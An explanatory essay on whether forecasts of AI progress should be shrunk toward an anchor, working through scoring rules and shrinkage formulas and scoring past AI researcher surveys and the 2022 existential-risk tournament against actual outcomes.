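# Should expert forecasts about AI progress and risk be statistically regressed?

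## What does it mean to regress a forecast?

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) put dates, quantities and probabilities on what AI systems will be able to do and on the harm they might cause. They come from AI researchers answering surveys, from specialist groups that model trends in computing power, and from superforecasters, people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. These forecasts differ widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, compares a large survey of AI researchers with prediction markets and computing-based models. The survey's median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The markets and models put artificial general intelligence, a similar though not identical idea, in the 2030s. The review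 also found that the field lacks forecasts with known outcomes that could be used to check such numbers.

Regressing, or shrinking, an estimate means moving it part of the way toward an average or some other sensible default, called the anchor. Statisticians have long done this with estimates that contain a lot of error. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 90% chance, but only 30% of similar events have happened in the past. The shrunk forecast lies somewhere between the two. Shrinking works very well when its assumptions hold. Whether they hold for AI forecasts depends on what kind of error those forecasts contain.

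### Forecasts and their scores

In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), Waghmare and Ziegel define a probabilistic forecast as a probability distribution over the possible outcomes of a future event. For a yes-or-no event, the forecast can be given as one number, such as a 70% chance that some AI system passes a given exam by December. For a quantity, the forecast spreads probability over a range of values. A forecaster might give next year's top score on a benchmark (a standard test for AI systems) a 10% chance of falling below 50, a 50% chance of falling below 65 and a 90% chance of falling below 80.

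The most common score for yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the score for rain forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). His version added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2. His ten sample forecasts scored 0.19 on that scale (0.095 in the modern form). It rained on three of the ten occasions, and forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42, so the sample forecasts contained some information about when it would rain.

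The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so lower is better. An 80% forecast scores 0.22 if the event happens and 1.61 if it does not. The log and Brier scores differ most when a confident forecast is wrong. A 1% forecast for an event that then happens gets a Brier score of 0.98, just under the maximum of 1, but a log score of 4.6, on a scale with no maximum.

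Both scores are "proper", meaning that forecasters expect to do best by stating what they believe. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a Brier score of 0.21 by saying 70%, 0.25 by saying 90%, and 0.30 by saying 100%. For forecasts of quantities, Waghmare and Ziegel describe a related score, the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the whole forecast distribution with the outcome. If the outcome is 70, a single prediction of 60 scores 10, while a forecast that gives 60 and 80 a 50% chance each scores 5.

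A forecaster is calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about eight in ten of the events they give an 80% chance occur. Brier examined a series of 85 rain forecasts and found that they were not calibrated. It rained half the time when the forecast chance was 80% or more, 29% of the time when it was between 40% and 59%, and 7% of the time when it was below 20%. Rain was more frequent when the forecast chance was higher, but the forecasts were too extreme, and Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust the scale. Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. Somebody who quotes the long-run frequency of rain every day is well calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella today.

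### Why noise makes forecasts too extreme

Firms that did exceptionally well last year will probably do somewhat worse as a group this year, and last year's worst firms will probably do somewhat better, even if nothing has changed inside them. This is called regression to the mean. It happens because results depend on both lasting quality and luck. The top firms tend to have had good luck, which doesn't carry over to the next year.

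Forecasts behave in the same way. The boldest forecasts in a batch are bold partly because the forecasters had good evidence and partly because their errors happened to point outward. How far to pull them back follows from a short calculation. Let the true value differ from the anchor by an amount s, the signal, which averages zero over many cases. The forecast picks up s but adds noise n, which also averages zero and is unrelated to s:

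true value = anchor + s

forecast = anchor + s + n

Now correct the forecast by keeping only a fraction w of its distance from the anchor:

corrected forecast = anchor + w × (forecast − anchor)

The error of the corrected forecast is w(s + n) − s, and its average square over many cases is

(1 − w)² × signal variance + w² × noise variance

The first term is the price of discarding signal, the second the price of keeping noise. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best compromise:

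**w = signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance)**

If the forecast contains no noise, w is 1 and the forecast doesn't change, but if it is all noise, w is 0 and the anchor is the best available guess. Surprises that occur after the forecast add the same amount to the error whatever w is, so they don't affect which w is best.

As a hypothetical example, suppose benchmarks of a certain type gain 20 points a year on average, which serves as the anchor. True gains vary around that average with a standard deviation of 8 points (variance 64), and a forecaster's noise has a standard deviation of 6 points (variance 36). Then w = 64 / (64 + 36) = 0.64, and a forecast gain of 45 points becomes 20 + 0.64 × 25 = 36 points. Over many such forecasts, regression reduces the root-mean-square error from 6 points to 4.8 without any new knowledge about particular benchmarks.

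### The classic case for shrinking

In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for the US Defense Department's research agency, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky turned this logic into advice for experts. They argued that people match their predictions to their impressions. An editor who finds a manuscript more impressive than 95% of others predicts sales in the top 5%. The editor would readily admit that book sales are very hard to predict, but makes no allowance for how weakly impressions predict them.

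Their corrective procedure has five steps. First, the expert picks a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to supply a base rate. Second, they estimate the average and spread of outcomes in that class. Third, they make an intuitive estimate for the case at hand. Fourth, they estimate predictability, the correlation between such predictions and outcomes. Fifth, they multiply the intuitive estimate's distance from the class average by that correlation and add the result to the average. In their example, books of a certain kind sell 4,000 copies on average, and the expert's intuitive estimate for a new one is 12,000. The expert says they could tell which of two manuscripts would sell better 80% of the time. This converts roughly to a correlation of 0.6 (2 × 0.8 − 1), so the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies.

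Kahneman and Tversky multiply by the correlation, while the rule above multiplies by a ratio of variances. Both follow from the same formula, in which the best multiplier is always the correlation times the standard deviation of the true values, divided by that of the forecasts. Predictions made by matching have the same standard deviation as the outcomes, so the multiplier is just the correlation. In the benchmark example, the correlation is 0.8, and the standard deviation is 8 points for the true gains and 10 for the forecasts. The multiplier is therefore 0.8 × 8/10, or 0.64, as before.

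Kahneman and Tversky granted that this procedure almost never predicts anything remarkable, which an expert might well object to. They answered that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly flagging many ordinary ones, and that in most situations the harm from the false alarms outweighs the benefit of the catches. They also acknowledged that nobody had systematically evaluated the procedure, and that estimates of predictability can themselves be distorted by hindsight. Some problems, they wrote, are "essentially unique" and offer little or no base rate to start from, such as predicting when an effective cure for leukaemia will be found. Predicting when a new kind of AI will arrive looks much more like predicting that cure than like predicting the sales of a novel.

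Statisticians had reached shrinkage by a separate route. In 1961 James and Stein showed that pulling noisy measurements of three or more quantities toward a common point gives a lower expected total squared error than taking each measurement at face value. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, used a version of this method to predict 18 baseball players' batting averages for the rest of the season from their averages after 45 turns at bat. The early averages varied hardly more than they would have by luck alone, so the formula kept only 21% of each player's distance from the group average. Total squared error fell from 17.56 to 5.01 on their rescaled measure, and 15 of the 18 predictions improved.

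One of the three estimates that got worse was Roberto Clemente's. He had started at .400, the formula lowered his estimate to .290, and he went on to hit .346. Clemente was a known star, but the formula did not use his record from earlier seasons. Efron and Morris therefore also tested a variant that limits how far any single estimate can move, and one setting put him at .351. The formula's guarantee applies to the total error over all the players, not to the error for an individual outlier. So the case for shrinking AI forecasts is strongest for a large batch of similar questions and weaker for a single question that someone has specific reasons to think is exceptional. The baseball formula also used the spread of the 18 averages to estimate how much to shrink them, which is not possible with a single forecast.

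### Noise and bias

The derivation assumed that the errors average out to zero, which is true of noise by definition. Bias is error in the same direction in every forecast, so it doesn't average out, and shrinking the forecasts can make it worse.

Suppose forecasters are timid and report only half of the departure they ought to expect, so that forecast = anchor + 0.5s + n. Keep the signal variance at 64 and let the noise variance be 4. Redoing the minimisation gives

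w = (0.5 × 64) / (0.25 × 64 + 4) = 1.6

The best correction now multiplies the forecasts' distance from the anchor by 1.6. Shrinking these forecasts because experts are generally noisy would move them closer to the anchor when they are already too close. With a noise variance of 16, the timidity and the noise cancel exactly, so w is 1 and the forecasts need no correction, even though they have both faults.

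Knowing that a forecast is noisy is not enough to decide which way to correct it. It also matters whether someone has already removed some of the noise. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging of forecasters works almost entirely by reducing noise, so a group average has less noise left for shrinking to correct.

### Regressing outcomes on forecasts

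Where forecasts have come due, the right multiplier can come from the record instead of from assumptions about variances. The economists Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz set out the method in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts* (1969). Collect past forecasts with their outcomes and fit a straight line, here with distances measured from the anchor:

**outcome − anchor = α + β × (forecast − anchor)**

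β is the correction slope. If the forecasts contain pure noise of the kind in the derivation, β estimates w. A slope below 1 means the forecasts were too far from the anchor and shrinking them would have helped. A slope above 1 means they were too close, as with the timid forecasters. The intercept α measures error that all the forecasts share regardless of their size. If α isn't 0, multiplying the forecasts' distances from the anchor cannot correct them. When α is 0 and β is 1, the record gives no reason for this type of correction.

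The slope can mislead when read without the intercept, as one of Mincer and Zarnowitz's own cases shows. They examined eleven annual forecasts of US gross national product from 1953 to 1963. For forecasts of change, the anchor is the last known value, so distance from the anchor is growth. Actual growth averaged 19.8 billion dollars a year, but the forecasters had expected 11.3 billion. The fitted slope was 0.676. Using it alone to shrink the forecasts toward no change would have cut their average to about 7.6 billion, further from the truth. The intercept was 12.16, and the full correction, 12.16 + 0.676 × 11.3, recovers the actual average of 19.8 billion. The forecasters reacted too strongly to differences between years, but they also expected far too little growth overall, so the full correction raises every growth forecast below about 37.5 billion.

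Mincer and Zarnowitz also split the mean squared error into parts. For this set, the shared underestimate accounted for 34.7% of it and the faulty slope for 9.0%. The remaining 56.3% was scatter that no straight-line correction could remove. Correcting the slope alone would therefore have removed only the smallest of the three parts.

The slope of 0.676 came from only eleven observations, and its difference from 1 could have been due to chance. Errors in the starting figure, which statistical agencies later revise, also tend to lower the slope. The slope depends on the anchor too. When Mincer and Zarnowitz compared forecast and actual levels of national product instead of changes, the same forecasts gave a slope of 0.950.

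For yes-or-no forecasts, statisticians fit the same line on log odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), as in *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization*, where a slope below 1 again indicates overconfident predictions. With α at zero, a slope of 0.5 turns 90% into 75%, and a slope of 2 turns 75% into 90%. A slope below 1 pulls forecasts toward 50%, so a slope of 0.5 also raises a forecast of 1% to about 9%. Shrinking toward a base rate instead requires applying the slope to the difference between the forecast's log odds and the base rate's log odds.

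Failing a test of this general kind does not prove that forecasters have a psychological bias. In *Behavioral Machine Learning*, Frank, Gao and Yang (2023) ran a related test, which checks whether revisions to a forecast predict its later error, on machine-learning forecasts of company earnings. The algorithms also failed, although their average squared error over the full period was 7% lower than that of human analysts. They failed partly because they are designed to shrink their estimates, which adds some bias but reduces variance. A correction slope describes a pattern in past errors, and several quite different causes can produce the same slope.

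### Shrinking, stretching and widening

People who say that forecasts should be "regressed" often mean one of several operations, which can have opposite effects. Shrinking a forecast moves it part of the way toward an anchor. Stretching it, which forecasters also call extremizing, moves it further from the anchor. Widening it keeps the centre fixed and gives more probability to outcomes far from it on both sides.

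Suppose the best AI system scores 40 on a benchmark today. A forecaster expects the best score in a year to be 60, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 5. How likely is a score above 75?

| Operation | Centre | Standard deviation | Chance of a score above 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 5 | 0.13% |
| Shrink halfway to today's 40 | 50 | 5 | almost nil |
| Stretch by half, away from 40 | 70 | 5 | 16% |
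| Widen | 60 | 10 | 6.7% |

Humility about the forecast could be a reason either to shrink it or to widen it. In this case, shrinking nearly rules out the dramatic outcome, while widening makes it about fifty times more likely. Anyone worried about surprises therefore needs to specify which they recommend.

Kahneman and Tversky recommended moving the best guess toward the average of the reference class and, as a separate step, widening the interval toward the spread of that class. They reported that people's intervals are usually too narrow. Ranges that should have contained the true value 98% of the time typically missed it in more than a quarter of cases. Under standard assumptions, the interval for a single case should be √(1 − ρ²) times as wide as the interval for the class, where ρ is the correlation between predictions and outcomes. With a correlation of 0.40, which many people would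 think respectable, the interval should be only 8% narrower than the interval for the class.

### The anchor decides the direction

Shrinking lowered the forecast in the table because the anchor chosen was today's score. Suppose the benchmark has been climbing steeply, and extending its recent trend gives 80 in a year. The forecaster's 60 is then above today's score but below the trend. Shrinking it halfway toward today's score gives 50, and shrinking it halfway toward the trend gives 70. Both corrections use the same formula and the same w, and both could seem cautious. The first reflects caution about believing in rapid progress, and the second reflects caution about betting that a steady trend will suddenly slow down.

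Which way a date moves also depends on the anchor. A forecast of artificial general intelligence in 2040 would move later if shrunk toward the 2047 survey median that Sarma and colleagues cite, and earlier if shrunk toward the markets and models that point to the 2030s. The definitions differ somewhat between those sources, so either number is an awkward anchor for the other. Even with identical definitions, the shrinkage formula could not determine which anchor to use, because the anchor is one of its inputs. The case for a particular anchor has to come from evidence about how well it has predicted before.

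## How accurate were the AI researchers surveyed since 2016?

The survey median of 2047 comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. Each round asks researchers who have published at leading AI venues when machines will be able to do various things. The first answers are now ten years old, so we can compare them with what has happened since.

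| Round | Venues | Respondents | Response rate | Median for high-level machine intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | 17% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which AI Impacts published in 2026, gives the results of the December 2024 round. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, describes its methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Her team writes to every author it can reach from the chosen publication venues, about 20,000 people in 2023. The invitation is vague about the topic and respondents get about $50, which should both make the sample less skewed toward people with strong views about AI.

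High-level machine intelligence is the survey's term for the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are told to assume that science continues without major disruption. Some give the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of an event. Others give the chance that it happens within a fixed number of years. The choice of form affects the answers, and so does the way analysts fit curves to them, as Adamczewski (2024) shows in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

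### Scoring the 2016 milestones

Nobody can score the forecasts of high-level machine intelligence yet, but the 2016 round also asked about 32 narrower milestones, from folding laundry to proving theorems, and some of the forecast dates have passed. Patrick Levermore of the research organisation Rethink Priorities graded those forecasts in February 2023 in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*. The post first reported a Brier score of 0.19, later revised to 0.21.

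Levermore used all 32 milestones for which respondents had given the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of feasibility. The survey called a task feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year of choosing to. Levermore couldn't observe what labs could have done, so he looked for public results and allowed an extra year for the work. He therefore counted a milestone as feasible within 5.5 years of the survey if some AI had publicly passed it within 6.5 years. By his count, AI had passed ten milestones, and the researchers had expected about nine.

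| Chance the researchers gave | Milestones | Reached by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10% to 49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50% to 89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

The researchers' score of 0.21 is better than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% to everything. Someone who knew in advance that ten of the 32 milestones would be met, but not which ones, could also have scored 0.21 by giving each a 31% chance. Nobody in 2016 knew the total, so the researchers deserve credit for getting the overall pace about right. Their knowledge of which milestones would come first barely improved their score.

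The researchers ordered the milestones better than chance, but their forecasts were spread out too far for the information behind them. When Levermore reassigned the forecasts to milestones at random, the score worsened to 0.31. That was a single draw, and the average over all possible reassignments is lower, at 0.27. Fitting a line to Levermore's data gives a correction slope of about 0.65, which favours moving each forecast about a third of the way toward the group's average forecast. The standard error is about 0.4, though, so the data from these 32 milestones are also compatible with no correction.

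Levermore also tested whether the researchers had been too optimistic or pessimistic overall. Multiplying all their waiting times by 1.5 worsened the score to 0.27, and dividing them by 1.5 worsened it to 0.29. Smaller shifts in either direction also made it worse. At least for the dates that had come due by early 2023, a general correction for either optimism or pessimism would have made the forecasts less accurate.

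Levermore lists some weaknesses in his method. He rounded each forecast down to the nearest stated probability, so a milestone given a 10% chance by year three and a 50% chance by year ten counted as 10% at 5.5 years. He thought this penalised the researchers unfairly, but it probably didn't matter much, since interpolating between the stated years gives a score of about 0.22. A bigger problem is that he was unsure how many milestones had been reached, with a 90% range of 7 to 15. He also had no evidence that accuracy over six years carries over to forecasts of several decades.

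### The same questions six years later

Scott Alexander graded the same milestones in his Asterisk essay *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023) and was at first even more impressed. He counted six that the 2016 researchers had dated too early and six too late. He then compared the 2016 forecasts with those from the 2022 round, in which a mostly new group answered the same questions.

| Milestone | 2016 median | 2022 median | Reached, as of mid-2023 |
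|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write a good high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Write simple Python algorithms | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer questions with no definite answer well | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Beat the best humans at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | no |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | mid-2021 | 2027 | no |

In the poker row, the median respondent to the 2022 survey expected AI to reach the milestone in 2027, but it had already done so in 2019. That year an AI called Pluribus beat professional players, including a World Series of Poker champion, and all three of the survey's judges agreed that this met the milestone. The question stayed in the 2022 survey to keep it identical to the first. Respondents also gave 2025 as the date for two other milestones that AI had reached in 2021, the Python one and grouping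 unfamiliar objects into classes.

Respondents may have assumed that a survey about the future wouldn't ask about the past, and concluded that they had misunderstood the question. Alexander checked this explanation against five more milestones that ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey closed, met by the judges' count. These were not trick questions, yet the median forecasts were four, five, five, nine and ten years. The right answer for all five was zero, because the survey defined a task as already feasible if a top lab could finish it within a year.

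Alexander reports that nine milestones came earlier than the 2022 medians and none came later. None could have come later yet, because he was writing in mid-2023 and the earliest median in the 2022 round was 2024, for Angry Birds. His other count is better evidence. Eight of the nine arrived before the year by which respondents had given them even a 10% chance of arriving. If the forecasts were calibrated, only about three of the 32 milestones should ever arrive that early. But this is weaker evidence of miscalibration than it seems, because ChatGPT accounts for five of the nine, and anyone it surprised would have missed all five.

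The respondents' answers look like guesses. The questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) estimates that the whole survey takes about 15 minutes and asks people to "just give us your current best guesses". In 2016, 15 of the 32 median forecasts were exactly ten years away. In 2022, 16 of them fell on 2027, exactly five years away, including those for winning at poker and assembling any LEGO set. Medians of round numbers tend to be round, so this doesn't prove that anyone was careless, but it does mean that the survey barely distinguished between half of its milestones. Alexander estimates a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the 2022 respondents expected milestones to be reached and the order in which they were reached.

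Each number also reflects fewer people's answers than the headline sample suggests, because each respondent sees a random selection of the questions. In 2023, most questions went to between 5% and 50% of respondents. With similar shares in 2022, a median could be based on fewer than 40 people. Many of them would have worked on something unrelated and had no particular insight into the question, such as a computer vision specialist asked about laundry.

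Vague questions add error that has nothing to do with the forecasters. Levermore judged in February 2023 that AI could not yet write a high school essay that would get high marks, while Alexander counted that milestone as reached. Alexander also marked two other milestones, transcribing speech and generating video of a scene from a new angle, as achieved when he graded the 2016 round but as not achieved when he graded the 2022 round. If two careful graders can't agree on what happened, a respondent with half a minute for the question can't have had a very exact event in mind. Grace says readers should treat the forecasts as rough estimates.

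### Does a moving median show bias?

The median forecast for the arrival of high-level machine intelligence moved one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060, and then 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey, to 2047. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the last two surveys. The median wait from the date of each survey fell from 45 years to 38 and then to 24.

Revisions to a well-made probability, such as the chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2050, should average out to zero. If forecasters can predict that they will give an event a higher probability next year, they should raise the probability now. By this principle, the revisions between surveys might suggest that the earlier forecasts were biased and that the current one is still too late.

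That rule doesn't apply to median dates. If a forecaster thinks that high-level machine intelligence has a 1.8% chance of arriving in any given year, the median wait is about 38 years. If it hasn't arrived a year later, the median wait is still 38 years, so the median date has slipped by a year. The date will predictably slip again if nothing happens the next year, though the forecaster has made no mistake. Alexander discusses an old joke known as Platt's law, that forecasts of transformative AI are always about 30 years away. He found that the survey's milestone dates slipped by a median of three years over the six years between 2016 and 2022. He suspects that respondents pick a number of years that sounds reasonable. He may be right, but an honest forecaster's median dates would also slip in the absence of news.

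The 13-year move went against this drift, so respondents must have changed their minds or the pool of respondents must have changed. Both happened to some extent. The 2023 round added four venues, and even between 2016 and 2022 only 45 of roughly 740 respondents were repeats, so the survey mostly compares different groups of people. Sarma and colleagues also warn that these samples may lean toward researchers who are optimistic about their field. Still, the simplest explanation is that ChatGPT and GPT-4 surprised people. One large surprise is weak evidence of bias, because it affects everyone at once and the next surprise could go the other way. A long run of revisions in the same direction would be much stronger evidence, but there have been only two moves, one of them by a single year.

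Forecasts for some individual milestones changed a lot before 2023. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the median date moved from 2051 to 2027 for winning the Putnam mathematics competition, a notoriously hard contest for undergraduates, from 2046 to 2032 for writing a bestselling novel, and from 2066 to 2037 for proving new theorems publishable in top mathematics journals. These were three of the most distant dates in the first survey, and regression to the mean would make the most extreme answers earlier even if nobody had learned anything. In 2022, a statistician could reasonably have averaged the two medians for the theorem question and arrived at the early 2050s.

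### The forecast about unsolved mathematics

Averaging would have been a mistake. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a related question from the December 2024 round. In his paraphrase, the question was when AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. The median answer was about 2054.

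It took less than two years. In September 2026, AI solved the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a central conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are for computers, in October. A Claude-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, followed in November. AIAIAI.FYI's *Research* for November also lists OpenAI papers that disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture and settled the Erdős–Rado sunflower conjecture. Todd writes that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

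The median forecast was too late under either reading of the survey question. It was about 28 years too late if the question required solving a Millennium problem. If any problem that mathematicians had left open counted, AI got there even sooner. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says that by July 2026 AI had made significant contributions to research mathematics on its own, for example on the unit distance problem, a question in geometry.

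If the chance of success were the same every year, a median of 30 years would imply only about a 4% chance of success within 21 months. Todd's own forecast was not much better, at 7% by December 2027. He explains that he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. The progress was also hard for respondents to foresee in 2024, because high school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in the middle of that year, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*.

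Todd chose this question because the miss was so large, and it would be unfair to judge the whole survey by it. Respondents in the 2023 round were far less cautious about several concrete tasks, such as building a payment-processing website from scratch, which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports they gave at least even odds by 2028. Even so, the mathematics results reveal a limit of the 2016 score. Levermore's grading rewarded the 2016 respondents for giving AI less than a 10% chance of proving publishable theorems within 5.5 years. They were right about that, but their median of 2066 was about 40 years too late, an error that a score taken after six years couldn't detect.

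The errors also differ by field. Levermore thought that AI had moved faster than the researchers expected in text and coding, and slower in games and robotics. Making every forecast earlier would have improved the one for theorems but worsened those for laundry and Angry Birds. Shrinking the 2054 forecast toward the slow pace at which mathematicians had solved such problems would have pushed it even later. Moving it halfway toward the five-year wait typical of milestones in the 2022 round would have given 2042, still 16 years late.

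## What did the 2022 existential-risk tournament show?

The surveyed researchers answered quickly and earned nothing extra for accuracy, so their errors may be a poor guide to how well careful forecasters can do. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, is a better test. Its 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, had months to work on their forecasts and could win money for accuracy. They still underestimated AI progress, but they overestimated progress in climate technology, so their record doesn't support a general rule that technology forecasts are too cautious.

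### How the tournament worked

The team of Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who pioneered the study of superforecasters, recruited participants through a notice titled *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*. The team asked for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks and offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. It also promised a training module that had improved forecasts in a randomised trial. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), one participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics.

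*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the tournament as having four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions online in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. Later, each superforecaster group merged with an expert group, and the combined group debated again and submitted new forecasts. Teams wrote up their main arguments, and the organisers gave prizes for good ones.

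For questions about 2024 and 2030, the organisers promised to award prizes for accuracy after those dates. For later dates, when accuracy would take too long to check, they used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters also predict the other participants' answers and earn more the closer they get. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments suit this subject badly, partly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. Reciprocal scoring gives feedback quickly, but it directly measures only how well forecasters know each other's opinions.

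*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion. Opinions did shift within each group on when a single AI system would pass a set of demanding tests, including a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to expose it as a machine. Rose Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the standard deviation of the superforecasters' median dates fell by 38% during the tournament, so they had in effect shrunk their forecasts toward one another's before anyone scored them. The standard deviation among the AI experts rose by 35%, but only nine of them answered, so one or two people could account for the rise.

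The Forecasting Research Institute counts 172 questions in the tournament. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, it scored the 38 that had known answers by mid-2025. Those questions covered nuclear and biological weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture, AI benchmarks and other indicators of AI progress.

### The AI questions

The institute's summary of that report, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives results for three benchmarks and one competition. MATH contains free-response problems from mathematics contests, MMLU contains multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level, and QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long passages. For the competition, forecasters predicted when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for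 high school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Question | Probability superforecasters gave to the outcome | Probability domain experts gave to the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These probabilities are for ranges of outcomes, because a forecast spread over a continuous range gives almost no probability to any exact score. On questions like these, forecasters state percentiles. For the date of advanced AI, for example, they gave the years by which they saw a 5%, 50% and 95% chance. An analyst can draw a curve through the stated points and read off the probability of any range. When a benchmark score is high, the natural range is that score or higher. For the Olympiad, it is July 2025 or earlier.

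Suppose a forecaster gives a benchmark score a 5% chance of falling below 50, a 50% chance of falling below 60 and a 95% chance of falling below 75. The actual score is 72. A straight line between the last two points puts 86% of the probability below 72, which leaves a 14% chance of a score at least that high. A bell curve through the same two points gives about 9%. If the actual score were 80, it would lie above every stated point, and the estimated chance of a score that high would depend entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. Differences of a few percentage points in the table therefore don't mean much, especially near the bottom of the scale.

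Over many questions, a calibrated forecaster would give an average chance of 50%, not 100%, to a score at least as high as the actual one. This is because the outcome would land in the top 10% of their distribution 10% of the time and in the top half 50% of the time. By that standard the experts did well on QuALITY, where they gave 43.5%, so the result was only slightly above the middle of their forecasts. The superforecasters were well below 50% on all four questions.

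Bad luck could plausibly explain the experts' result, but it is a less convincing explanation of the superforecasters'. If the four outcomes were independent and the forecasts calibrated, an average as low as the experts' 24.6% would come up about 4% of the time, and one as low as the superforecasters' 9.7% about once in a thousand times. But the outcomes were not independent. All four questions were about how well AI can read and reason, and a better language model tends to do better on all of them. If the outcomes were perfectly correlated, they would count as a single observation, and the chances would rise to about 25% and 10%. The true chances are somewhere between these two cases.

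Including the Olympiad question also biases the results toward surprises. It asked when AI would win gold, so it could be scored by mid-2025 only if AI had won by then. If AI had progressed more slowly than expected, the question would still have been open. The three benchmarks don't seem to have this problem. Without the Olympiad, the averages are 12.2% for superforecasters and 30% for experts. Under the generous assumption of independence, calibrated forecasters would do as badly as the superforecasters about 0.8% of the time and as badly as the experts about 12% of the time.

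Other evidence makes a shared bias more likely. In *AI forecasting two years in*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt describes earlier forecasts for MATH and MMLU, which he had commissioned and then scored in mid-2022. Actual performance was far into the upper tail of those forecasts too. Two sets of forecasters therefore underestimated progress on the same benchmarks, and the XPT participants were still revising their forecasts when the first miss became known.

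In the teams' written arguments about advanced AI, which Hadshar summarises, some participants pointed out that recent progress had been impressive. Others replied that this gave too much weight to the recent past and too little to the longer view, or that the forecasting site Metaculus was too optimistic about AI. The first reply is an argument for shrinking forecasts towards the longer history of AI. These arguments were about long-run questions, not the benchmarks, but if participants reasoned the same way about the benchmarks, this would have pushed their forecasts in the wrong direction.

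Forecasts of spending on AI training were cautious as well. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares them with Epoch AI's estimates of yearly growth, which ranged from 34% to 91%. The superforecasters' figures ranged from 6% to 11% and the experts' from 6% to 20%. Over ten years, growth of 11% a year would multiply spending by about 2.8, while 34% a year would multiply it by almost 19. Epoch's figures are estimates too, so this comparison doesn't prove the participants wrong. Still, anyone who expected spending to grow so slowly had less reason to expect large gains on benchmarks.

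### The climate questions

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median domain expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The median forecasts were 0.32 million tonnes for superforecasters and 0.60 million for experts, which were 32 and 60 times the actual amount. Cutting the superforecasters' figure by 90% would still have left it about three times too high.

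With the present value as the anchor, the climate and AI forecasts need opposite corrections. Shrinking the climate forecasts toward no change would have moved them in the right direction, but the AI forecasts predicted too little change and needed to be moved further from the present value. A correction fitted to all technology forecasts together would combine these opposite errors and could easily come out near zero, even though neither set of forecasts was good.

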